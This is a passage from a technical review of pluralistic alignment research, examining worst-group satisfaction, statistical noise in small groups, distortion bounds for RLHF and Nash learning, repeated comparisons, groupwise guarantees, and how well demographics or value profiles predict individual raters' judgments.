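On reviews, sharing data helped most when the minority was smallest. On maths, it helped most at 5% and did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004. Mukherjee and colleagues also built the groups to have a trait in common, which gives sharing data an advantage in this test.

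Their theoretical bound is stronger than the method can support. It limits the error in each group's reward model, and it shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just the group's part of it. That is plausible for the shared traits. But a group's weights on those traits have to be learned from its own choices, and if it had made none, they could not be learned from any amount of other people's data.

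### When the minority is whoever gave low ratings

Unlike simulated groups, real people can report how satisfied they are. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) uses ratings from people who sought emotional support in 1,300 conversations and regularly rated their supporter's messages from one to five stars. The researchers counted a person as part of the majority if more than 60% of their ratings were four or five stars. Everyone else was in the minority, which accounted for 18.6% of conversations.

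A minority defined by its low ratings will always look badly served. It may consist of people with unusual preferences, people who had poor conversations, or people who rarely give anything four stars. There is little sign in the ratings that the majority and minority have opposite tastes. Both gave high ratings more often to emotional support than to questions, advice and information (94% versus 91% in the majority, 44% versus 33% in the minority).

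Fu and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user's satisfaction rating would be high or low. They scored the predictions with F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when every prediction is right. Training separate models for two clusters of users raised the minority's F1 from 0.37 to 0.70 in one version of the system. Better predictions could help a developer notice unhappy users, but they don't show that anyone became happier.

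### Why small groups look worse than they are

If half of 100 people say an answer satisfied them, the standard error of that share is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. With 25 people the standard error doubles to 10 points. In Fu and colleagues' study, subgroups of two to five users had F1 scores anywhere from 0.00 to 1.00. Scores from so few users give almost no information about how well the method works for similar people.

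Taking the minimum makes this worse, because it selects whichever group scored lowest by chance. The table shows the worst-group satisfaction that researchers would find on average if a model truly satisfied 70% of every group.

| People per group | 2 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65% | 56% | 52% |
| 100 | 67% | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 68% | 67% |

Splitting the same 1,000 people into more groups would lower the worst-group score even if the model did not change, so worst-group scores from studies with different numbers of groups are not comparable. This bias matters less when one group is much less satisfied than the rest, because that group will usually have the lowest score despite the noise.

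The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is biased too, because luck helps determine which group scores highest. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups that preferred short, detailed or technical answers. One reward model trained on everyone's choices agreed with the best-served group 56.2% of the time and with the worst-served group 40.3% of the time, a gap of 15.9 points. Clustering the raters and training a reward model for each cluster reduced the gap to 9.6 points.

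The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 80, 96 and 67 comparisons for the three groups. With so few comparisons, three equally well-served groups would show an average gap of about 9 points by chance. The remaining 9.6-point gap could therefore all be noise, and the original 15.9-point gap is only weak evidence of unequal treatment.

Overall agreement rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, more than chance would explain, but the starting point was below the 50% expected from random guessing. The study labels one group the majority and the other two minorities, but all three had 20 raters, so it can't show that large groups' preferences override those of small ones. With separate reward models, the group labelled the majority had the lowest agreement, at 63.5%. The study tested only reward models and did not use them to tune a language model.

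### Partial pooling and intervals

Partial pooling, the idea behind HUMAINE's group adjustments, reduces the noise by moving each group's score towards the overall average, and moving small groups furthest:

Pooled score = overall average + k × (group's score − overall average)

k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical size of real differences between groups, and s is the standard error of the group's score. Suppose the overall average is 70%, τ is 5 points, and one group scores 60%. With 100 people in the group, s is about 4.9 points, k (the weight on the group's own score) is about 0.51, and the pooled score is about 65%. The pooled score would be about 68% with 25 people and about 61% with 1,000. SharedRep-RLHF applies a related idea to reward models.

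Pooling can make a badly served small group look better off than it is, so it makes sense to also publish the unpooled score with an uncertainty interval.

Those intervals have to be wider when researchers pick out the least satisfied of many groups. For a single group of 100 people with a true satisfaction of 70%, a 95% interval extends about 9 points either way. With ten such groups, each interval has to extend about 13 points either way for all ten to contain the true values 95% of the time. Researchers can instead use half of the data to find the least satisfied group and the other half to estimate its satisfaction. The selection doesn't bias that estimate, but the estimate uses half as many people.

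### Group size and the cost to everyone else

Worst-group satisfaction does not depend on how many people are in the group. Suppose a change to a model raises satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.51 for 1% of users and lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60 for the other 99%. The worst-group score improves, but the person-weighted average falls from about 0.90 to 0.60, and few people would call the result a better model.

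Defenders of the measure can answer that the person-weighted average already reflects size, which is why it missed the collapse at 10:1. There are also rules in between. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, describe a family of them from earlier work by Park and colleagues:

Score = (1/α) × log(average of e^(α × satisfaction))

The score is defined as the ordinary average at α = 0 and approaches the minimum as α becomes more negative. For 100 people, 80 in the majority and 20 in the minority, each with their group's satisfaction from the opening example, Model A still leads by 0.75 to 0.74 at α = −1. Model B leads by 0.74 to 0.71 at α = −2 and by 0.74 to 0.59 at α = −5. The formula accounts for both the minority's size and the severity of its loss, but someone has to choose α, which is a moral judgment about how much a minority's loss should count.

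Srewa and colleagues' experiments show that focusing on the worst-matched group can make a model match other groups less well. They tuned small models to match the opinions of different countries and US demographic groups, using another model's predictions of those opinions as the target. In one test, the models had to rank the answers to survey questions in each group's order of preference. They compared training based only on the worst-matched group with their own method, which gives every group some weight and badly matched groups more. Training based only on the worst-matched group produced a higher score for the worst group than their method did (0.294 rather than 0.285) but a lower average (0.434 rather than 0.499). The drop in the average was about seven times as large as the worst group's gain.

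In most of the other tests, though, training on the worst group alone produced a lower worst-group score than the adaptive method did. Training this way discards information in the other groups' scores that the model could learn from. So some of the apparent loss comes from a poor training method, and a developer can use worst-group satisfaction to evaluate a model without training on it directly.

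A developer can also limit how much other people give up by setting a floor, a minimum score that every group must reach. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximize total welfare subject to limits on how much any individual or group may be harmed. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is the special case with the strictest possible limit. With a floor of 0.5 for each group, Model A would fail, and the developer would choose the passing model with the highest person-weighted average. Nobody would then have to give up a lot to lift a group from 0.70 to 0.71. The result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of measurable features of the answers, and it doesn't determine where the floor should be.

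### Who counts as a group

The same ratings can favour either model depending on how researchers group the users. Suppose they split the users in the opening example by age, and each age band has the same 80–20 mix of majority and minority. Model A scores 0.78 in every band and Model B scores 0.74, so Model A now has the higher worst-group satisfaction.

Researchers can guard against this by fixing the groups before they see any results and by reporting results for several different divisions. They can also derive the groups from people's choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Clustering perfectly separated the simulated users in Chakraborty and colleagues' study, but those users had sharply different preferences. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters only partly matched the true groups, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Real preferences are likely to divide less cleanly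 into groups than those in either simulation.

Treating each person as a group of one would remove the boundaries between groups and return to Sen's version of the principle. But one person who dislikes every answer would then give all models the same lowest score, and a single careless rating could decide a comparison.

Group averages also hide badly served members of well-served groups. Model B's majority averages 0.75, which could mean that all 80 people score 0.75, or that 60 score 1 and 20 score 0. In the second case, 20 people get nothing from the model, as many as in the whole minority, but worst-group satisfaction is still 0.70. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies guarantees for each group's average utility, which also allow some members to be badly served.

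In Fu and colleagues' results, for example, the version of the system that raised the minority's F1 to 0.70 also had a lower F1 for detecting low ratings within the majority, down from 0.21 to 0.08. The models had become better at recognizing unhappy users in the minority, where unhappiness was common, and worse at recognizing them in the majority.

One remedy is to report the average satisfaction of the worst-served fifth of people, whichever group they belong to. If 20 members of Model B's majority score 0, its worst-served fifth averages 0, while Model A's averages 0.3 if everyone in its minority is equally satisfied. This measure needs several ratings from each person, because with only one, the bottom fifth will include many people who happened to get a bad answer.

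## Can comparisons between answers reveal how well users are served on average?

Calculating worst-group satisfaction or the alternative averages requires a number for how satisfied each person is. Most of the data developers collect contain no such number. A comparison records which of two answers someone prefers but not by how much, so a large loss in satisfaction can go undetected.

Suppose people value answers A and B as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1.

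| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.33 | 0.70 |

If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the votes, although its average utility is less than half of B's. The majority would lose almost nothing by getting B, while the minority would lose everything by getting A. The votes would be the same if the 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0 and the 40% only slightly preferred B, but A would then be much better on average. No method that uses only the 60–40 result can tell the two populations apart.

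### What inconsistent choices reveal

Real people don't always pick the answer they value more. This helps because someone who barely prefers A will sometimes choose B, whereas someone with a strong preference almost never chooses the answer they value less. Researchers can model this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, with β × (value of A − value of B) in place of the gap in rewards. The temperature parameter β sets how reliably people's choices follow their values. (This is a different β from the one that set how hard a developer tunes a model.) At β = 5, people in the 60% group pick A only 56% of the time, because the two answers are worth nearly the same to them. People in the 40% group pick A 0.7% of the time. Overall, A wins 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 34% of comparisons, so B now correctly wins the vote.

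This depends on treating inconsistent choices as a sign of a mild preference. The formula contains only the product of β and the gap in value, so someone with β = 5 and a gap of 0.2 chooses like someone with β = 1 and a gap of 1. Both pick their favourite 73% of the time. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has the same β. In practice, the careless annotators whom Ghafouri and colleagues found would be mistaken for people with mild preferences.

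### The loss that no method can avoid

Gölz and colleagues describe satisfying users on average as a minimal requirement for pluralistic alignment. To measure how far a method falls short of it, they adapted the idea of distortion from voting theory:

Distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

In the opening example, a method that chose A would have a distortion of 0.70/0.33, or about 2.1. Researchers usually report the worst case, the highest distortion a method could have for any population.

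Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same β, and that an unlimited number of people compare answers. They analyse one prompt at a time and do not consider how to predict preferences about new answers. Even under these generous conditions, some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison.

A second example shows why. Suppose 20% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. At β = 5, the small group picks A 99.3% of the time and the large group picks it 38% of the time, so A wins 50% of comparisons overall, even though its average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08.

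This happens because the formula's curve flattens as preferences get stronger. When the large group's preference for B is slight, each unit of utility moves the vote about 2.5 times as much as it does for the small group, whose members already choose their preferred answer nearly 100% of the time. The same total utility therefore counts for more when it is spread over many people than when it is concentrated in a few.

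With only two answers, a method could toss a coin and get A half the time. But suppose there are 100 answers, and the other 98 are just like B. Every pair then ties, nothing in the data identifies A, and a random guess finds it once in 100 tries. The average utility of guessing is about 0.081, for a distortion of nearly 2.5. With more answers and a slighter preference for B, the distortion approaches a limit:

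Best possible worst-case distortion = (β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The limit gets worse as people become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. If people always chose the answer they preferred, the limit would be infinite. But when choices are noisier, a method needs more of them to estimate anything. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. That corresponds to β of about 4.6 and a limit of 2.34, so the best methods guarantee at least 43% of the achievable average utility.

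### How RLHF can do much worse

With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, RLHF's reward model ranks answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn candidate. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. It favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

If developers set no limit on how far the tuned model can move from the original, RLHF's worst-case distortion is above the best possible figure but at most its square. At β = 5, it is between 2.53 and 6.42. When β is large, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the best possible figure.

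When developers limit how far the model moves, as they normally do, the worst case grows exponentially with β. The following example uses the structure of Gölz and colleagues' proof, with numbers for β = 5.

| Answer | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Z easily beats both X and Y. Y wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, because a few users strongly prefer it, and X wins 3.2%. If Z is 150 times as common as X or Y in the candidate sets, nearly all the evidence about X and Y comes from comparisons with Z, so the reward model scores Y above X.

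This error would be harmless if the tuned model were free to give Z. But suppose the original model writes X and Y equally often and almost never writes Z, and the developer limits how much tuning can change those frequencies. RLHF then makes the model answer Y almost every time. Users get an average of 0.03 when they could have had 0.194, a distortion of about 6.5. At β = 10, the distortion for a similar population can exceed 600.

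Replacing the repeated copies of Z with 150 paraphrases of it would have the same effect. This is a realistic worry because models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

Gölz and colleagues also consider the case where the selection of one answer for a comparison depends on the other answer in the pair. RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit, whatever β is. They apply this result to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the same Bradley–Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In theory, the top model on such a leaderboard could give users far less utility on average than a lower-ranked one.

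### Nash learning from human feedback

In the example above, people prefer X to Y in 71% of direct comparisons. RLHF does not capture this preference because it reduces all the comparisons to one score per answer and fits the common pairs best. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the win rate for each pair. Two models play a game in which each does well if people prefer its answers to the other's. The solution is a model that no permitted rival beats more than half the time. In the example, that model gives X.

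Sometimes no single answer is best. Different majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. The solution is then to pick one of the three at random, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning reaches the best possible bound. The model with the highest average utility is one of the permitted rivals, so the Nash model must win at least half of its comparisons against it. At β = 5, thinly spread utility counts for at most 2.53 times as much in these comparisons as concentrated utility, so the rival's average utility is at most 2.53 times the Nash model's.

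The proof holds for any population, any way of choosing pairs and any limit on how far training may move the model, but it concerns only the worst case. It doesn't show that Nash learning beats RLHF for a typical population, and Nash learning can't distinguish A from B in the 20–80 example either.

### A defence of RLHF

The exponential loss in the X, Y and Z example requires candidate answers that look very different from what the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match, and *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the second is better read as a refinement of the first than as a rebuttal.

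They analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within a fixed range, and traced the exponential loss to the mismatch between the distribution of candidate answers and that of the original model's answers. When the two distributions are the same, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows only in proportion to β, as the best possible bound does. In the example, if the candidates came from the original model, most comparisons would pair X directly with Y, and X would get the higher reward.

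When the distribution of candidate answers differs from that of the original model's output, the worst case in a representative setting grows roughly as β × B, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency among the candidates to its frequency in the model's output. B is 2.3 for a tenfold difference and 6.9 for a thousandfold difference. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* therefore describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

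That conclusion about the exponential result is fair, but it depends on where developers get their candidate answers. A team that samples answers from the model it is about to tune satisfies the condition at first, although the match weakens if the team reuses the data for a later model. If a team instead trains on comparisons of other companies' models, it may be far from satisfying the condition.

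Making candidates more varied also creates a mismatch. The prompt for diverse values that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used raised traditional answers from about 4% of candidates to at least 15%. That increase adds only about 1.3 to B if one counts types of answer rather than exact wordings, so the mismatch is probably worth accepting to get candidates that minorities want. But the method also makes each answer depend on the others in the set, and the unlimited distortion that Gölz and colleagues describe arises under that kind of dependence. Nobody has worked out whether the dependence causes problems in this case.

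"In proportion to β" allows for a constant factor, and Gölz and colleagues' lower bound implies that RLHF's worst-case distortion is still about twice the optimum when β is large. Both papers' guarantees also assume an idealized reward model that can give each answer whatever score fits best. Halpern and colleagues report a failure that these guarantees don't cover. A reward model that has to score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another that every annotator likes less.

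### Asking the same person more than once

The unavoidable loss comes from having only one comparison per person. With enough information about individuals, a method could estimate how much each person values each answer and average the results. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single model, but that finding this average takes more information about annotators than ordinary comparisons provide.

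Repeated comparisons by the same person can provide more information. In the 20–80 example, suppose each person compares A and B three times, choosing afresh each time. A wins all three comparisons for 24% of people and B wins all three for 19%, which shows that more of the strong preferences are on A's side. Two comparisons per person wouldn't be enough, since each answer would win both for 31% of people.

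Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repetitions it takes to rank models by average utility. The obvious method estimates each person's gap in value, cuts off impossible estimates, and averages. If the closest two models differ by Δ in average utility, it needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions per person and task, because cutting off the extremes makes strong preferences look weaker than they are. Better estimators need only about log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate. One of these replaces each person's record of W wins in d comparisons with:

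Estimated gap = (1/β) × (H_W − H_(d−W))

H_k is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 is 0. If someone picks A in nine of ten comparisons at β = 5, the estimate is (2.83 − 1)/5, or about 0.37.

The number of repetitions needed grows only logarithmically, but with a constant that depends on β, so it can still be large. At β = 5, for someone who values A at 1 and B at 0, the formula gives an average of 0.57 after ten comparisons and 0.92 after a hundred. Another of Aiyer and Shao's algorithms varies the number of repetitions at random, so that most people face only a few and a small number face many.

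Actual data fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were spread over different questions and models. People who compare the same pair ten times will also probably remember their earlier answers, in which case the later ones add no information. The method also requires a known value of β.

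Other kinds of question may be more practical. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which asking each person to make two comparisons of different answers, or to choose the best of three, reveals the whole range of preferences if people's values have a simple enough structure. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Guarantees for each group

Distortion can be low for the whole population but high for a minority. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the optimal bound to every group at once. Each group's benchmark is the fixed mix of answers that would serve that group best. To meet the bound, the model has to know which groups a user belongs to, and it can give different groups different answers.

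That would be easy if groups never overlapped, because a developer could run Nash learning separately for each. But someone can be over 65 and an expert, and six overlapping groups allow up to 64 combinations, many with hardly any members. The algorithm instead keeps one mix of answers for each group. A user gets a weighted blend of their groups' mixes, and each comparison they make updates all of those mixes. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it doubles if the smallest group is half the size.

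Tailoring can bring distortion below 1. If half the users want only answer A and the other half want only B, every fixed mix has an average utility of 0.5. A model that can identify each user's group can reach an average of 1, for a distortion of 0.5. The guarantee is also much stronger when a group's members share a favourite, because disagreement within the group then causes little loss of utility.

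The researchers tested the algorithm on data from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted and rated four coffees. They rescaled the ratings of 3,369 people and used them as each person's utilities. Each algorithm they tested received only one simulated comparison per person, not the ratings themselves. The researchers then used the ratings of people left out of training to calculate how well each algorithm served six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

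| Method | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| Groupwise algorithm | 1.08 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 |
| Same algorithm, without the separate groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The worst-served group got about 93% of its achievable utility from the groupwise algorithm and 78% from Nash learning. Most of the improvement came from tailoring, because the same algorithm did little better than Nash learning when it treated everyone alike. Compared with no training, both population-wide methods raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-served group would have been better off with a coffee chosen at random.

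These figures come from simulated choices that always followed the ratings, for which the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisy choices at β = 4, the results were 1.09 for the groupwise algorithm and 1.27 for Nash learning, compared with a bound of 2.07, so the worst case greatly overstates the loss in this population. The numbers are small partly because the setup kept every method's mix fairly close to an equal chance of each coffee.

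Brodkey and colleagues also chose the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, and included some whose tastes differed from the average, which makes a benefit from tailoring more likely. People also differ less over four coffees than they might over answers about religion or grief. A parallel test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" gave 1.07 against 1.36, but Claude Haiku 4.5 generated the ratings by playing sixteen personas. Serving the answers at random did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six were wrong. This suggests that serving options at random works well for minorities only when all the options are decent.

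### From one ratio to each person's gain

Measuring distortion by group still doesn't show which individuals gain or lose. Wojtowicz and colleagues summarize a model by its impact, a list of numbers that can be combined with any participant's preferences to calculate that person's welfare.

The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the answers. For every choice the deployed model makes between two answers, the method subtracts one half from the model's probability of giving the first answer, then multiplies the result by the first answer's features minus the second's. The average of these products over all choices is the impact. It measures how far the model leans towards each feature compared with choosing by coin toss.

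Suppose the features are brevity and warmth. Ana's weights on them are 1 and 0.5, and Ben's are −0.5 and 1.

| | Impact (brevity, warmth) | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.163 |

Ana's gain from Model 1 is 1 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. Ben's is −0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.10 = 0, so Ben would do just as well if the model chose at random. A ratio of averages would show that Model 1 is worse than Model 2 but not that the whole difference comes from Ben's lower gain.

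The approach also makes it easy to find the model that is best on average, because everyone's gain is a simple sum. That model always gives the answer with the higher average utility, so it can leave someone with unusual weights worse off than chance every time. But to calculate anyone's gain, researchers need that person's weights on a common scale. If they estimate Ana's weights as twice as large just because she chooses more consistently, her interests count double.

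### Choosing whom to ask

Learning individual preferences takes many human judgments, and developers increasingly have a language model predict some of them. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to allocate a limited number of human judgments where they help most.

Their method scores each person by how accurate the training labels are for them, counting a human label as perfect and a predicted one by its expected squared error. It then repeatedly picks the question with the largest gain:

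Gain ≈ expected error removed × priority of the person × (person's current score + 0.5)^(ρ−1)

Developers can raise the priority of people who matter most for an application. The setting ρ determines how much extra weight goes to people whose preferences the labels represent badly. At ρ = 1, these people get no extra weight. At ρ = −5, removing the same error counts about four times as much for someone with a score of 0.6 as for someone with a score of 0.9.

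Ding and colleagues used this rule, with extra priority for a chosen tenth of the people, to replace 20% of the predicted labels with true ones, then tuned a small model on the result. A model trained only on true labels predicted preferences better than one trained only on predicted labels, and the tuned model closed 75% to 86% of that gap. The people were personas with synthetic preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators.

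Ding and colleagues use the term "welfare" for their objective, but it measures the accuracy of labels, not the value of answers. In the opening example, perfectly accurate labels would still show that 60% prefer A, and a developer who followed them would deliver 0.33 instead of 0.70. Selecting annotators better can correct errors about which answer people prefer, but it doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer it.

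### The distortion of a deployed model

The worst-case figures describe training methods. A guarantee of 2.34 means only that a model trained with the method will deliver between 43% and 100% of the achievable average utility. Two models trained by the same method on different populations can fall at opposite ends of that range.

An evaluator would need to know what users ask, how often the model gives each answer, and how much those answers are worth to a representative sample of users to calculate the actual figure. They would also need the same values for answers the model could have given but doesn't, because the numerator is the best achievable average. That average depends on how far the developer is willing to move from the original model. Brodkey and colleagues could do the calculation because there were only four coffees and everyone in the analysis had rated them, whereas a language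 model can write an enormous number of answers to a single prompt.

The ratio also depends on where zero lies, which comparisons can't determine, just as they can't for MaxMin-RLHF's rewards. If every answer in the opening example were worth 1 more to everyone, the distortion of choosing A would fall from 2.1 to 1.70/1.33, or about 1.3. Rating scales set the zero point only by convention.

An evaluator can still calculate distortion for a limited set of answers by having the same people rate all of them, as long as the report states which answers were included and what a score of zero means. Adding a better answer to the set would raise a model's distortion even if the model hadn't changed.

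## Which measures need demographic data?

Researchers must know every rater's age to report satisfaction by age, but not to calculate what share of raters preferred one answer to another. Demographic data are costly to collect and risky to hold, so the table shows which measures need them.

| Measure | Demographics needed | Other data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by demographic group | For every rater | Enough ratings in each group |
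| Worst-group satisfaction, demographic groups | For every rater | Satisfaction scores |
| Distortion by demographic group | For every rater | What each answer is worth to each rater |
| Match to a demographic group's survey answers | For every respondent | Enough respondents in each group |
| Match to a country's survey answers | To weight or check the sample | Survey answers |
| Coverage on OvertonBench | To weight or check the sample | Each participant's votes and ratings |
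| Average satisfaction or distortion, whole population | To weight or check the sample | Satisfaction scores or values of answers |
| Coverage of public discussions | None | Comments |
| Worst-group satisfaction, groups inferred from choices | None | Several choices and satisfaction scores linked to each person |
| Satisfaction of the worst-served fifth | None | Several ratings linked to each person |
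| Pairwise calibration (explained below) | None | Several people's votes on the same pair |

"None" means only that the calculation works without demographic data. Anyone who claims that the result holds for a whole country still has to check that the people in the data resemble its population. Some systems, such as the groupwise algorithm tested on coffee ratings, also require each user's group memberships during use.

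### Three uses of the same data

Researchers use demographic fields to draw a representative sample, to report results by group, and to predict what an individual wants, and each use has different requirements.

Drawing a sample requires the least demographic data. Researchers can check each person's age and region at recruitment, calculate a weight, and store only that weight with the ratings. Reporting results by group requires keeping each person's demographic data linked to their ratings, but it doesn't assume that members of a group agree. Predicting a person's preferences from their group relies on the stronger assumption that you can learn a good deal about someone from their group.

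Differences between demographic groups can be worth reporting even when demographics barely predict individuals' judgments. In the HUMAINE data, demographics explained only about 1% of the variation in those judgments, but a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups can explain that little. Suppose raters fall into two equal groups, and 55% of one group and 45% of the other prefer answer A. Each group is 0.05 from the average, and 0.05² is 1% of the total variance of 0.25, so group membership explains 1% of the variation. Guessing a person's vote from their group would be right only 55% of the time, but a developer would probably want to know about the gap.

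The figure is even less informative about small groups. If a model satisfies 20% of a group that makes up 1% of users, and 80% of everyone else, group membership explains about 2% of the variation in satisfaction.

### How well demographics predict individual judgments

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared how well several kinds of information about a rater predict that person's answers. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 2, on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. The table shows how often it predicted the exact answer on three large datasets. "Past ratings" means up to 32 of the person's earlier answers, or up to 16 for chatbot toxicity.

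| Dataset | No information | All demographics | Value profile | Past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey (OpinionQA) | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Chatbot toxicity | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |

Demographics helped a lot on the opinion survey and hardly at all on the other two. Most of the gain on the survey came from politics. Political ideology alone raised accuracy to 59.2%, while sex, race, education and income each raised it by half a point or less. Ideology is itself a set of opinions, so it isn't surprising that it predicts other opinions. A test on PRISM had only about 8,000 ratings, so its results were too noisy to rank the methods.

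Past behaviour did better than demographics in another setting too. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) used what Reddit users had revealed about themselves to predict their verdicts on other people's conduct. Demographic details were the most useful kind of self-disclosure, but five of the user's earlier comments on similar matters were more useful.

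A model can also appear to learn from demographics when it is learning to recognize individuals. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 to predict ratings in five datasets from the text and the annotator's age, gender, race and education. These attributes improved predictions for new texts when the annotators had appeared in training, but added almost nothing when the annotators were new. For annotators seen in training, an identification number helped much more than the attributes, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference.

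Orlikowski and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated among people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data. There was no consistent gain for common combinations. The model was apparently using rare profiles to identify individuals. The researchers also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more. Their data can't rule this out, because there is no second person with the same profile to test.

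Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They combined many attributes, including ideology and sexuality, and trained a model to place annotators who gave similar labels close together. Its F1 was 0.725 on hate speech and 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.608 and 0.543 for a model that learned each annotator's labels separately without demographic data.

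These gains are less impressive because the models without demographics scored only slightly better, or worse, than a model that gave every text the same label. Calling every text hateful would score about 0.60, and calling every text toxic about 0.62. The researchers also divided the data by text rather than by annotator. Their counts imply that at most one of the 2,263 annotators in the hate speech test was new to the model, so it could have used rare demographic profiles to identify individual annotators. In the toxicity test, about a third of the annotators were new. Scoring them separately would show whether the demographic patterns hold for people the model hasn't seen.

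### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

Instead of training a model, many researchers tell an LLM judge what kind of person to imitate. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models this way on the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It compared the distribution of each model's ratings with that of real annotators from the group it was imitating, using a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on the Wasserstein distance.

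When no group was named, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Similarity was higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, by 0.047 in models tuned to follow instructions and by 0.089 in untuned models. The larger gap equals moving about a third of all ratings one step on the five-point scale.

Naming a group had little effect on the tuned models on average, but it moved their ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, especially on offensiveness. Naming two attributes at once made the harm on offensiveness worse. So a developer who names a minority group to make such a judge stand in for missing raters may estimate those raters' views less accurately than by naming no group. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) likewise reports that adding attributes can reduce agreement between models and people.

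### Describing people by their values

The value profiles in the table above are short written descriptions of what a person seems to care about. Sorensen and colleagues produced each one by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro some of a person's ratings and asking it to list the values behind them. One profile for the toxicity data begins with a high tolerance for offensive language and a focus on intent rather than impact. Gemma then predicted the person's remaining ratings from the profile alone. On the large datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarized.

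The researchers also grouped people by choosing a small set of profiles and assigning each person to the one that best predicted their ratings. On chatbot toxicity, two such groups raised accuracy to 75.6%, while grouping people by country left it at 71.6%. The two profile groups had almost the same demographic makeup, so a report broken down by age, race and gender would not have shown the main disagreement. On the opinion survey, by contrast, the profile groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, even though the method was given no data on ideology.

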